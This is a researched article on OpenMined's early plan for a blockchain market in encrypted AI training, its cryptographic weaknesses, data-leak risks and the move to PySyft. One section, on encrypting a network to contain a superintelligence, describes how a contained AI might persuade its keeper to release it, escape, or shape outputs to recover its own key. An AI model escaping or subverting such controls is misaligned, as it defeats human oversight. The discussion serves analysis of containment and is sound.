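# Andrew Trask's early OpenMined plan for a blockchain market in AI training, and what became of it

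## Encrypted neural networks and the case for paying data owners

OpenMined is an open-source community, now also a non-profit foundation, that builds software for learning from private data without exposing it. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, started it in 2017. Its first plan was a market in which people would keep their data at home, train other people's encrypted AI models on it, and collect payment from Sonar, a program on a blockchain. OpenMined had dropped parts of that system by December 2017 and turned to PySyft, a library for private machine learning, but its work in 2025 and 2026 again included payment for data owners.

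In 2018 O'Reilly, the technology publisher, introduced Trask to a conference audience as an Oxford doctoral student in technical AI safety who had written the textbook *Grokking Deep Learning* and taught on an online Udacity course. A later profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Andrew Trask*, lists him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and as OpenMined's leader.

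### The methods behind the plan

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction. Training measures the error in the network's predictions and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. The gradient is the list of proposed shifts. If a network that grades film reviews labels a glowing one negative, the gradient might include an increase of 0.02 in the weight on the word "superb".

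Companies usually copy everyone's data to one place before training a model on it. Federated learning instead sends the model to the data and collects only the updates. Ten hospitals could each train a copy of a tumour detector on their own scans and send back the changes to its weights, while the scans stay at the hospital.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without reading them. A person can encrypt 2 and 3, give both ciphertexts (the encrypted versions) to a stranger and ask for the sum. The stranger returns a third ciphertext, which only the key holder can decrypt to get 5.

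Secure multi-party computation serves a similar purpose by splitting each number into shares. One server might hold 83 and another −33, which add up to a salary of 50. If the split is random enough, neither share reveals anything alone. Each server can still add up its shares of a thousand salaries, and combining the two sums discloses only the total. *Private Image Analysis with MPC* (2017) applies the method to image recognition, using two servers that hold each private value only as shares.

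A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared database with no central owner. It holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, such as $100 to whoever first raises a model's accuracy by one percentage point.

### Encrypting the model and leaving the data readable

The technical idea behind the market came from Trask's tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* (17 March 2017). Most earlier work that combined neural networks with homomorphic encryption had encrypted the data, but Trask encrypted the network and trained it on readable data. His main reason was that people who encrypt their data must all use the same key before one network can learn from all of them, which leaves no one with a key of their own. A company can instead send an encrypted network to one person, who trains it on data that never leaves their possession. The company then decrypts the returned network, encrypts it again under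 a new key and sends it to the next person. Neither person can use the network or tell that both received the same one.

Homomorphic schemes of this kind handle addition and multiplication, and most of what a neural network does reduces to those. The awkward part is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Trask replaced it with the opening terms of its Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a curve:

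σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

Calculating these terms requires only addition, multiplication by constants and repeated multiplication. At x = 1 they give 0.7313, against a true value of 0.7311. At x = 3, however, they give 1.19, which is outside the sigmoid's range, and once x exceeds about 3.14, adding more terms makes the approximation worse. The method therefore works only while the numbers inside the network stay small.

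Decimals were the other difficulty. The encryption accepts only whole numbers, so Trask multiplied everything by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1,000, the product 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000, and dividing by 1,000 twice gives back 0.1.

The encryption itself rests on one relation. Let x be the secret list of numbers (here the network's weights), c the ciphertext, S the secret key, w a fixed scaling number and e a little random noise. Encryption picks c so that

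Sc = wx + e

and the key holder recovers x by computing Sc, dividing by w and rounding. Suppose x is the single number 5, w is 16 and e is 3. Then Sc is 83, and 83 divided by 16 is about 5.19, which rounds to 5. The noise makes the message hard to find without S and disappears in the rounding for anyone who has S. Adding two ciphertexts adds the messages, but it adds the noise too, and once the total noise passes half of w the rounding gives a wrong answer.

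The scheme uses a step called key switching to let other people encrypt. When S is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, c is only a scaled and slightly noisy copy of x and hides nothing. A second matrix, M, converts this copy into a ciphertext under a random secret key. Since M can be used to encrypt but not to decrypt, it can serve as a public key.

Trask tried the method on two tasks. The first was XOR, a standard toy problem in which the network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The weights, training error and predictions stayed encrypted, but the inputs were unencrypted ones and zeros. The second was sorting reviews from the film site IMDB into positive and negative. The network processed about two reviews a second, and its running accuracy rose from about 65% after 100 reviews to 75.6% after 1,042.

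That is modest evidence of learning. The 1,042 reviews were about 4% of the training set, and at that speed one pass through the whole set would have taken more than three hours. Trask gave no score for the same network without encryption, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. To follow progress, he also decrypted each prediction during the run, which only the key holder could do.

### A scheme that was already broken

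Trask chose his encryption scheme because it was easy to explain. He wrote that two other schemes, YASHE and FV, were probably better, and that his choice was "slightly less advanced (and possibly less secure)". He called it "Efficient Integer Vector Homomorphic Encryption". The name, notation and key-switching step match a scheme that Zhou and Wornell proposed in *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* (2014) as a practical alternative to slower general-purpose methods.

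Cryptographers had broken that scheme before Trask used it. In August 2016, seven months before his post, Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay described three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*.

The most damaging attack works when the attacker can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. They submit a list of zeros with the number w in one position, and the decryption gives them one column of the hidden part of the secret key. A few of these requests, one per column, reveal the whole key. Bogos and colleagues recovered the key this way under several settings, including those Zhou and Wornell had recommended.

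Another attack applies when someone sends the same secret to many people under different public keys. Each ciphertext gives linear equations in the secret, and an eavesdropper who collects enough of them can solve for it with basic algebra. The last attack recovers a secret bit by bit from encryptions of that secret plus numbers the attacker has picked.

The attack on repeated messages matters for a market in model training. A company in a hurry would send the same weights to many people at once, rather than pass its network from person to person. Encrypting each copy under a different key, as Trask advised, would then create the conditions the eavesdropper needs.

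Trask's printed code also fails to generate noise for the public key. It takes random fractions between 0 and 1 and cuts off everything after the decimal point, so the noise is always zero. Anyone who holds the public key can therefore work out the secret key by subtraction and division.

Trask offered the code as a toy and noted that the idea works with any scheme that supports addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers, so the attacks do not refute it. Given the attacks, though, the demonstration showed only that a small network can learn through encrypted arithmetic. It left open whether a company could safely hand a valuable network to strangers, as a market would require.

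In the autumn Trask told the news site IBTimes UK that homomorphic encryption suited small models, and that secure multi-party computation was more feasible for big ones because it replaces heavy calculation with communication between a few participants.

### Could a key contain a superintelligence?

The post's title refers to Trask's proposal of encryption as a possible technical answer to Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. He argued that an encrypted network could learn without limit, but its predictions would be unreadable until a human decrypted them with the secret key, and the outside world would be just as unreadable to the network. The human could decrypt the whole network or only individual predictions, which Trask thought was safer.

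Readers who debated the post online doubted that this addressed the main problem. One objected that nobody could reason about what such a system was trying to achieve, and that a locked-up superintelligence could still persuade its keeper to release it or escape in some way no one had foreseen. Another pointed out that the usual worry is an AI that pursues the wrong goal, and that hiding the meaning of its outputs does not correct that goal.

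Some readers partly defended the post. One allowed that a system might be trapped if it had no social skill and no contact with the world except through the key, unless it broke its own encryption or somebody foolishly gave it the key unasked. Another argued that an AI unable to read its own sensors could not tell which actions served its goal. A third defended the post's proposal more narrowly, as a way to stop bad actors from tampering with an AI before it becomes powerful.

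The strongest argument for encrypting a network is that it can keep a thief from using a stolen copy. Encryption is much weaker as containment, because Trask wanted an AI able to cure cancer, and a cure is of no use until someone decrypts it and acts on it. The key offers no protection after decryption, so a human has to judge the output on its merits. Under the scheme in the post, releasing even single predictions would also be a cryptographic risk, because a system that could shape its outputs and access the decrypted results would have what the key-recovery attack requires.

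Trask (2017) soon proposed using encrypted networks for police surveillance in *Safe crime detection*, published on 5 June. The encrypted detectors would expose only criminals, and the prototype was a spam filter. Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues (2020) later built a similar detector for extremist messages in *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*. They conceded that the agency could secretly make the detector return the message itself, and their design assumes that the agency does not want to.

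### Who should own what the data teaches

Trask makes his economic argument most fully in IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, an article that quotes him at length. The article is undated, but IBTimes UK's running list of AI stories places it between reports on Hawking's interview with Wired and his speech in Lisbon. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, put the speech on Monday 6 November 2017 and the interview in the week before, so the article dates from about the first week of November.

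The argument starts from the need to copy data into one place to train a model, and whoever gathers the data ends up owning the model. IBTimes UK gave the example of medical startups that buy MRI scans, train a model on them and sell the use of it back to the hospital system. The patients scanned own no part of the model. Epicenter's *Andrew Trask*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, lists other problems with this arrangement: a few large companies hold most of the data, startups can get little of it, and nobody can collect the most sensitive kinds, such as markers of depression.

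If an encrypted model can be sent to where the data is kept, people could rent out access to their data without handing over a copy. That would give them more bargaining power, because a buyer without a copy would have to pay again to train the next model. IBTimes UK distinguished OpenMined, which would sell gradients, from projects that sold data, such as Ocean, or models, such as Numerai.

The project's stated goals went beyond rent. According to IBTimes UK, individuals were to keep ownership of the models trained on their data and have a claim on the income. The encryption doesn't secure either of these. In his March post, Trask had written that the company "retain[s] control over the IP in the neural network", and in his design the company holds the secret key. Data owners can refuse access, so they can demand a fee for each round of training. To get a share of what the model earns afterwards,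 they would also need an enforceable agreement.

Trask proposed decentralised ownership. OpenMined was trying to assemble what he called "the most valuable digital asset ever", and he wanted "hard structures" to keep any single holder from controlling it. Each person would in effect vote for their own benefit and perhaps that of their local community. He imagined 50 people training a useful model together, with a blockchain to host it and pay its owner publicly. He said OpenMined "didn't start by looking into blockchain", and it planned no initial coin offering, a sale of new digital tokens that many blockchain projects of the time used to raise money.

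He also hoped that the payments might grow into something like a universal basic income. The comparison is loose, because a basic income pays everyone equally, while *Introducing Open Mined* (Sun Yin, August 2017) described paying people according to how much their data improved a model's accuracy. Under that rule, someone with a rare disease could earn well, while someone whose data resembled a million other people's might earn almost nothing. IBTimes UK printed no estimate of what an ordinary person would receive.

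Trask thought persuading consumers would be harder than building the technology. He said they did not know what their data was worth and would have to change their habits, gather their records in one place and train a model on them. He saw the best opening in American health care, where hospital networks will not share records with one another but patients can demand theirs from any provider. Patients could combine these records and add location and diet data to make them more valuable. Trask may have been right about consumers, but he had little basis yet for considering the technology the smaller problem, since his demonstration processed two reviews a second and used broken encryption.

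## How the Sonar marketplace was meant to work

OpenMined's 2017 system had four parts. Data scientists built and encrypted their models with Syft, the library that became PySyft. Capsule managed encryption keys. Sonar, the smart contract, held the bounties and a record of each model. A program called Mine ran on each data owner's machine. PRIMO.ai's *OpenMined*, a wiki page that apparently draws on an article by Jesus Rodriguez, describes all four, and OpenMined's code repositories show how far the developers got.

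### One training job

Suppose a data scientist wants to predict how many times a patient will return to hospital next year. The data scientist builds a model with Syft, encrypts its weights and submits it through PySonar, a Python library that links a notebook on their machine to Sonar.

OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client* explains that a neural network is too big to store on a blockchain, so the model goes to IPFS, a file-sharing network. IPFS computes each file's address from its contents, so nobody can alter the model without changing the address. OpenMined described Sonar as a contract that holds the bounties and stores these addresses.

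A Mine searches Sonar for models that its owner's data could train. The owner can set a minimum reward or let the Mine accept jobs automatically based on their preferences. An adapter, a small conversion program, puts the owner's records into the format the model needs. The Mine then downloads the model, and Syft trains it on the local data and produces an encrypted gradient. Sonar collects the gradient, someone tests whether it improves the model, and Sonar pays the owner out of the bounty.

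Several of these details come from anoff's *Open Mined* (2017), a developer's list of questions and answers about the system. In August 2017, the list still had no answer for how a Mine would know whether it could run a given network, or what would happen to its results if the data scientist was offline.

Capsule's role was also unsettled. The PRIMO.ai page describes it as a server for PGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages. PGP does not allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the models would have needed separate homomorphic keys. In anoff's notes, however, Capsule also decrypts values from the training when the contract requests it.

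### What ran and what was only planned

OpenMined built a working proof of concept that ran on a single computer. One command started a simulated Ethereum blockchain in the computer's memory, IPFS, a Mine and the notebooks in which a user stepped through the demonstration. The command did not start Capsule, so the notebook probably handled the keys. Restarting Sonar's container erased every transaction. The encryption relied on phe, a Python library for Paillier, a homomorphic encryption scheme from 1999.

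This showed that the pieces could exchange files and messages. It involved no real money and no strangers with a reason to cheat.

Next, OpenMined planned an alpha release on the public Ethereum and Tendermint test networks, where coins have no value. IBTimes UK reported in November 2017 that the platform needed fast transactions. OpenMined planned to use Ethermint, which runs Ethereum contracts on Tendermint's blockchain software. About a month later, OpenMined archived the Mine program, and the notice on its *mine.js* cites changes in strategy.

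### Why the size of the model mattered

Paillier encryption lets anyone add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, but nobody can multiply two encrypted numbers without the key. This is enough to train a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Take a patient with 2 past admissions and 3 prescriptions, who returned to hospital once. The model has encrypted weights of 0.4 and 0.1, plus an encrypted constant of 0. The Mine calculates as follows, and every result is a ciphertext it cannot read:

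- Prediction: 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 + 0 = 1.1
- Error: 1.1 − 1 = 0.1
- Gradient for the two weights: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3
- Gradient for the constant: 0.1

The data scientist decrypts the gradient and moves each weight a little in the opposite direction, since the prediction was too high.

The method fails with a second layer, because that layer's encrypted weights have to be multiplied by the encrypted outputs of the first. More powerful schemes can do this, but they are slower and build up noise. Encryption also makes the model much larger. With a 2,048-bit key, a Paillier ciphertext takes up 512 bytes, compared with 4 for an ordinary number in a neural network. The increase hardly matters for ten weights, but a model with ten million would grow from 40 megabytes to about 5 gigabytes.

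Secure multi-party computation avoids most of this growth, since a share is about as big as the number it hides. But the servers must exchange messages for each round of multiplications. If every server talks to every other, three servers need three connections and 100 need 4,950. Trask therefore wanted very few participants to hold shares, and told IBTimes UK that OpenMined knew enough about its participants to arrange this. But a small group is easier to corrupt, and if all its members pooled their shares, they could read the model.

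He expected homomorphic encryption to meet much of the demand anyway, because most data scientists used small models, such as linear and logistic regression, on structured data.

### A market in gradients

IBTimes UK called OpenMined a "gradient marketplace" and described gradients as intelligence in "its purest and most liquid form". Selling data through Ocean meant giving up control of it. Numerai, a hedge fund that pays outsiders for stock-market models, and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, relied on a model being useful to more than one party.

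The description of gradients as liquid is doubtful. An asset is liquid when many people would buy it, but a gradient is calculated for one model at one moment in its training. In Sonar, it would also be encrypted under that model's key, so it would have only one possible buyer.

If a buyer refuses to pay, the data owner cannot sell the gradient to anyone else, which is a good reason to lock the bounty in a contract before training starts.

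### Paying for improvement

Pay was to follow the gain in the model's accuracy, according to Sun Yin. One simple way to do that, given here only as an illustration, is to share the bounty in proportion to the fall in error:

payment = bounty × (error before − error after) / (starting error − target error)

Suppose the bounty is 100, the starting error is 0.50 and the target is 0.30. The first data owner reduces the error to 0.40 and earns 100 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 50. A second owner has identical data, which doesn't improve the model any further, and earns 0. The remaining 50 is still available to anyone who can reduce the error further.

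The second owner's data was worth as much as the first's, but it arrived later. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, removes the effect of order by averaging each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival. Each owner would add 50 by coming first and 0 by coming second, so each would earn 25. Calculating Shapley payments exactly takes a lot of computation, because the buyer needs to know how well the model does with the data from every possible group of owners. Two owners form four groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million.

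anoff acknowledged that early training reduces the error much more than late training, and suggested paying owners better for later rounds so that they would stay. The notes also have many Mines training at once, with their gradients combined into a batch. A batch produces a single fall in error, so the contract would need some further rule to divide the payment among its members.

### Who measures the gain

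In anoff's notes, the data scientist, who is the buyer, checks new gradients against a validation set, a group of examples held back for testing. The buyer therefore reports the number that determines what they owe. In the illustration, a buyer who measured an error of 0.40 could report 0.48, pay 10 instead of the 50 due, and keep the improvement.

Moving the key to Capsule would only partly help. The buyer would still supply the validation set, and everyone would have to trust whoever ran Capsule. A contract on a public blockchain also has no private memory, so anyone could read a value that Capsule decrypted and sent to it.

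In *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*, Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018) designed a contract that measures how well the models perform. They worked at Algorithmia, which ran a marketplace for algorithms. In their design, the buyer deposits a reward, divides a dataset into small groups and publishes a hash of each, a short code that exposes any later change to the data. The contract randomly picks the groups to use for training, 80% of them by default, and the buyer reveals these. Contestants submit trained models. The buyer then reveals the remaining groups, and the contract tests the models on them and pays the reward for the best one.

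The buyer can't swap in misleading test data, because it wouldn't match the hashes. Keeping the test data secret doesn't help the buyer either, because the contract then scores the models on the training data. Copying a winning model earns nothing, since the contract pays only the first person to submit it.

One weakness was that a buyer who also produced blocks for the blockchain could influence the random choice. Kurtulmus and Daniel put the chance of getting a preferred split at 11% with 10 groups of data, but only 0.1% with 20.

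Kurtulmus and Daniel's protocol sacrificed privacy, since anyone could read the data and the submitted models. They cited Trask's post for a way to encrypt the weights, but left encryption out and warned that it would make the contract more expensive to run. Storage was already expensive. They calculated that writing MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits that takes up less than 12 megabytes, to Ethereum would have cost about $302,500 in January 2018.

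### Junk updates and deposits

A validation test also catches useless gradients, but the buyer has to decrypt and test each one, while the sender risks little. anoff proposed a trust system with fewer checks for a Mine that kept sending useful gradients, though a trusted Mine could still send useless ones later. When another developer asked whether someone could scrape many people's data from a website and collect a larger bounty, anoff suggested paying verified profiles more. According to the same notes, miners are not identifiable, so verification would have meant giving up some anonymity.

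OpenMined's *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, the early guide to Syft, includes in its reading list a tutorial on checking crowdsourced data with questions whose answers are already known. This check works when the buyer can see what each worker submits. In Sonar the data stayed with its owner, so the buyer could judge only the gradient.

Two years later, Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, published a Microsoft design that made bad contributions cost money. The buyer deposits a bounty and publishes hashes of 100 parts of a test set. The contract randomly chooses ten for the buyer to reveal at once, so that contributors can spot false labels before they take part. Each contributor then deposits one unit of currency and submits data, which updates the model. At the end the buyer reveals the other 90 parts, and the contract calculates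 each contributor's reward:

reward = L(previous model) − L(updated model)

Here L is the loss, a measure of error that ranges from 0 to 1. The contract repeats this calculation once for every unit in the bounty and drops anyone who can no longer afford the one-unit deposit.

With the earlier numbers and a bounty of 100, the first owner gains 0.10 in each of 100 rounds, or 10 in total. The owner with identical data gets back only the deposit. If a third person then raises the error from 0.40 to 0.45, they lose 0.05 in the first round and drop out. The penalty is small, but it means spammers lose money. About 90 units of the bounty stay locked in the contract permanently. Harris and Waggoner intended this, because a buyer who could recover unspent money would have a reason to choose a test set on which nobody did well.

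Harris and Waggoner also described a version that needs no test set. Contributors recover their deposits if, after a waiting period, the model's predictions still match the labels they submitted. If the predictions don't match, people whose earlier data passed this check can claim part of the deposit. In a simulation with IMDB film reviews, an attacker spent about twice as much on deposits as the honest contributor, who still made a profit while the model kept its accuracy. Harris and Waggoner recognised that this version gives people a reason to submit only data that matches what the model already predicts.

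This is the closest published design to Sonar's pay for improvement, but it too puts contributors' data on a public blockchain. Harris and Waggoner recommended it only for data that is safe to publish, such as a question about tomorrow's weather. The payment rule has since worked at scale in Gauntlet, the system in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which paid tokens for updates to a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, based on the loss before and after each update.

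### What a gradient gives away

Sonar's encryption protects the model from the data owner, but it doesn't protect the data from whoever holds the key. In the hospital example, the gradient was 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A buyer who decrypts it can divide the first two numbers by the third to get 2 and 3, the patient's admissions and prescriptions, even though Sonar was meant to keep that data with its owner.

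Combining many records makes them harder to reconstruct. A gradient averaged over a thousand patients would still have only three numbers in this model, far too few to recover everyone's record. But many of the people Trask hoped to pay would have only one medical history to offer. Paying owners by how much they improve the model also requires the buyer to test each owner's contribution separately, so the buyer can't be limited to seeing only the total, which would be the safest arrangement.

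The danger was publicly known that summer. In July, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) first posted *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, which pointed out that gradients can leak local data to a server that follows the rules but inspects what it receives. In their system, participants encrypt their gradients, and the server adds them up without being able to read them. Sonar could have used this method, but the buyer would then have needed another way to decide whom to pay.

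Researchers still disagree about how serious the risk is in practice. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that guess an image, calculate its gradient and adjust the guess until the gradient matches the real one. They judged these attacks unlikely to succeed against modern image systems, even when the gradient came from a single image.

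Other attacks solve for the data directly, as the division above does. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Their attacker only observed the training, without tampering with it. The attack uses gradients from a single training step, which a Mine was also meant to return, so it is the more relevant warning for Sonar.

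*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) showed that text can leak as well. One participant recovered other participants' exact sentences from the combined updates to a language model. Trask's encryption would have helped here, because a data owner in Sonar could not have read the updates.

### A model built to steal

A dishonest buyer could alter a model to make it leak data, rather than rely on leaks from an ordinary one. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) showed that a small change to a model's structure and weights can make its updates contain exact copies of users' data.

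OpenMined's followers had seen the problem in 2017. *OpenMined Introduction*, a blog post from that October based on the project's introductory video, suggested that a company could build such a calculation into its model, and that owners would miss it because the model was encrypted. It answered that the company would publish the model's specifications through the smart contract, and each owner would decide which models to accept.

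Owners can turn down a company they distrust or a purpose they dislike, but they can't check whether the encrypted weights match the published description. An owner might notice a strange extra layer, because the operations must be visible to the Mine that performs them, but couldn't read the weights inside it.

Wang and Li (2025) found in *Hear No Evil* that attacks using manipulated models cannot both reconstruct data well and stay hidden, and that participants can often detect them with basic monitoring. In Sonar, though, the monitoring software would have had only encrypted weights and gradients to examine. Monitoring also would not help against Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack, which leaves the model unchanged.

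The prototype also had a much simpler security flaw. According to anoff, PySonar saved models as pickles, a Python file format that can run any code its author put in the file when someone opens it. A malicious buyer could have posted a file that copied the owner's records directly, without using any mathematics. The notes describe pickling as the method "for now", and a format that stored only numbers would have fixed this flaw.

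## From blockchain to PySyft and remote data science, December 2017 to 2024

On 10 December 2017 OpenMined archived mine.js, the code for the Mine, citing "changes in strategy and roadmap". OpenMined directed contributors to PySyft and to another repository, named OpenMined.

That other repository held an application built with Unity, a game engine. According to Towards Data Science's *How OpenMined uses your idle consoles to train the next generation*, OpenMined wanted ordinary people to train models, but few of them owned the graphics cards that data scientists used. Unity could run the same code on game consoles, phones and older computers. So OpenMined still expected people to train models at home, but its guide to the application had only "TODO" under the heading "Marketplace Mechanics".

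The plan to pay people lasted at least two months longer than the Mine. On 11 January 2018 Epicenter still presented OpenMined as a platform that combined encryption with blockchain technology and gave users an incentive to train models. Two days later OpenMined held a hackathon in more than 20 cities. Nuit Blanche's *openmined hackathon in paris saturday* (2018) quotes a mission statement with no mention of blockchain or payment, and the hackathon's three coding projects were all about neural networks and the software that runs them. But OpenMined (2018) planned its next hackathon for mid-February, and Trask's talk there on the project's architecture was still due to cover Sonar, under the heading "renumeration and reputation".

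By the autumn, the market had disappeared from descriptions of Trask's work. The programme entry for his *Building safe artificial intelligence with OpenMined* (2018), a talk in London that October, lists encryption, federated learning and differential privacy, which limits what results reveal about any one person. The notes to TWIML AI's *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask* (2019), a podcast interview from the following March, cover similar topics. Neither mentions a blockchain or a market.

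No public explanation from Trask has been found, and none of the ten posts that OpenMined lists under his name has a title about blockchain or the market, so the reasons can only be inferred.

Even in 2017, Trask told IBTimes UK that machine learning was the "core technology", and he valued blockchain mainly as a way to keep ownership dispersed. The market also had little to trade until the library could train useful networks, which Paillier encryption did not allow. Secure multi-party computation is a poor fit for strangers who pick up jobs from a public blockchain. That poor fit is probably the strongest explanation for Sonar's disappearance, because PySyft moved to multi-party computation in the same year.

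Sponsorship may explain why OpenMined went so long without returning to its market plan. OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* shows that the PyTorch team funded work on phones and web browsers, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) funded work on datasets that stay with their owners. Neither project needed a blockchain. But the funding came after OpenMined had moved away from blockchain, so it cannot have caused that move.

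### PySyft becomes an extension of PyTorch

OpenMined first introduced PySyft as a "Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library". In a later guide, OpenMined described it as a way to separate private data from model training by using multi-party computation within PyTorch, the deep learning library that Facebook developed. The guide included the warning "Do NOT use this code to protect data (private or otherwise)".

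*A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (Ryffel, Trask and colleagues, 2018) describes how the new version worked. PyTorch stores data and weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers. PySyft attached a chain of objects to each tensor. A command such as "add" passed along the chain, and each object could change how or where the command ran.

The most important of these objects is the pointer. When a user sends a tensor to another machine, the numbers move there, and the user keeps an empty tensor with a pointer that records who holds the numbers and where. For example, if a hospital's machine holds the numbers 2 and 3 and a researcher doubles a pointer to them, the hospital's machine calculates and keeps 4 and 6, and the researcher receives a pointer to the results. The "get" command brings the actual numbers back. Ryffel and colleagues described no check on who could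 use it, so pointers alone did not protect the data.

Multi-party computation used the same chain. One object converted decimals to whole numbers, much as Trask had done in his 2017 tutorial, and a list of pointers tracked the shares on different machines. The model's owner directed the training. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledged that nothing yet ensured every participant behaved honestly, and suggested adding authentication codes to the shares.

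They also added differential privacy, which addresses the leak through decrypted gradients that Sonar had left open. Each machine limits the size of its gradient and adds random noise before sending it. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, one person's record can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 4, the limit is about 55 times.

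Ryffel and colleagues tested this on two small public datasets, one of house prices in Boston and one of diabetes among Pima women, with δ set to 0.00001:

| ε | House prices (mean squared error) | Diabetes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

The house-price model's typical error rose only from about $4,900 to about $5,400 at the strongest setting. The diabetes results are much weaker than they look, because about 65% of the women in that dataset do not have diabetes, and a program that always predicted "no" would be right about 65% of the time. With ε at 1 or below, the trained model did worse than that. This kind of noise does less damage when there are more records to learn from, and this dataset has only 768.

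Speed was a bigger problem. Ten passes through the house-price data took 0.22 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and 10.1 seconds in PySyft, 46 times as long, even though all the participants were simulated on one machine. Ryffel and colleagues gave no separate time for training on secret shares.

PySyft was still hard to use in May 2020, according to *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020), a review of the available tools. It described PySyft as a low-level framework for advanced users and found no differential privacy in it, despite the 2018 experiments. The review also introduced a competing framework, Sherpa.ai, so its verdict was not disinterested.

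### PyGrid and the two kinds of federated learning

Researchers using PySyft needed a way to find data, and data owners needed a way to control access to it. OpenMined's *PyGrid*, a summary of a February 2020 presentation, describes a network for doing both. Each data owner runs a server, called a node, that holds its data. Researchers use a gateway to find which nodes have the datasets they want.

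In OpenMined's example, a hospital publishes a month of birth records on its node, adds search tags and names three people who may see the real values. Another researcher finds the records by their tags and receives a pointer. An attempt to copy the records produces an error. The researcher can still ask the node to add up the birth weights, retrieve the total and divide it by five, the number of babies.

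The average weight of five babies offers little protection, because anyone who knows four of the weights can work out the fifth. OpenMined planned to add two safeguards during 2020: a queue for data owners to review requests, and a privacy budget to track how much information had already leaked.

OpenMined's *Announcing 4 New Libraries for Federated Learning on Web and Mobile Devices* distinguishes two ways to use such a network. In model-centric federated learning, a server hosts a model that devices download and train. Google's phone keyboard learns typing habits this way. In data-centric federated learning, the server hosts a dataset, and researchers bring their models to it. Someone outside a major hospital could use the hospital's CT scans to train a detector for cancerous nodules without receiving the scans.

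Sonar was model-centric. OpenMined continued this approach with libraries for browsers, Android phones and iPhones, but PyGrid coordinated them centrally, and the announcement included no offer of payment to the phones' owners. The data-centric approach, which OpenMined was developing with UCSF, suits research better because a scientist usually wants to explore a dataset and try several models on it, rather than improve one fixed model over several weeks.

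### Syft 0.5 and control by the data owner

OpenMined then rebuilt PySyft, moving the 0.2 versions to a separate branch and ending support for them. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Cebere and colleagues, 2021) presented a version in which the data owner has the final say over what leaves their machine.

They demonstrated it with Duet, a direct connection between one data owner and one data scientist. The data scientist works with pointers, and every result stays in a store that the owner controls. To see a result, the data scientist must send a request, which the owner approves or denies by hand or through an automatic policy. The owner's machine runs only functions on an approved list. It also hides the details of error messages by default, since they could contain some of the data.

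Homomorphic encryption remained in use, but in a different role. In 2017 Trask had encrypted the model and left the data readable. In Hall and colleagues' system, the data owner ran the first layers of a network on an unencrypted image, encrypted the intermediate result and sent it to the model's owner, who ran the remaining layers on the encrypted numbers. Moving one more layer to the data owner's side cut the encrypted message from 270 to 140 kilobytes and the model owner's computing time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds. It also revealed more of the model to the data owner, and Hall and colleagues warned that sharing too many layers would expose the model to theft.

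### A remote data science request

OpenMined later brought PyGrid's work into PySyft and marked the PyGrid repository as deprecated. OpenMined's *PySyft from the ground up*, a tutorial for version 0.9, uses two invented characters to show how a request works. Owen manages data at a cancer research centre. Rachel, an outside researcher, wants to study the centre's breast cancer records, which are not allowed to leave the building.

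1. Owen sets up a server called a Datasite, uploads the records and creates a login for Rachel.
2. Rachel connects, prepares her machine learning code and submits it with her study.
3. Owen reads the code and approves or rejects it.
4. If he approves, Rachel runs the code on the real records from a distance and receives the result.

Rachel can write code for records she has never seen because PySyft datasets include mock data, which shows how the real data is organised without disclosing any of it. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), an independent comparison of such tools, explains that PySyft packages all the code into a single request that nobody can alter afterwards. The weaknesses it found are that PySyft does not convert different hospitals' records to a common format, and that a result loses its link to the code that produced it once a researcher retrieves it.

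Reading the code is not always enough to protect patients. Rachel could ask for the sum of all patients' ages and later for the same sum with one patient left out. If the answers are 5,000 and 4,930, that patient is 70. Each request looks harmless when Owen reviews it by itself.

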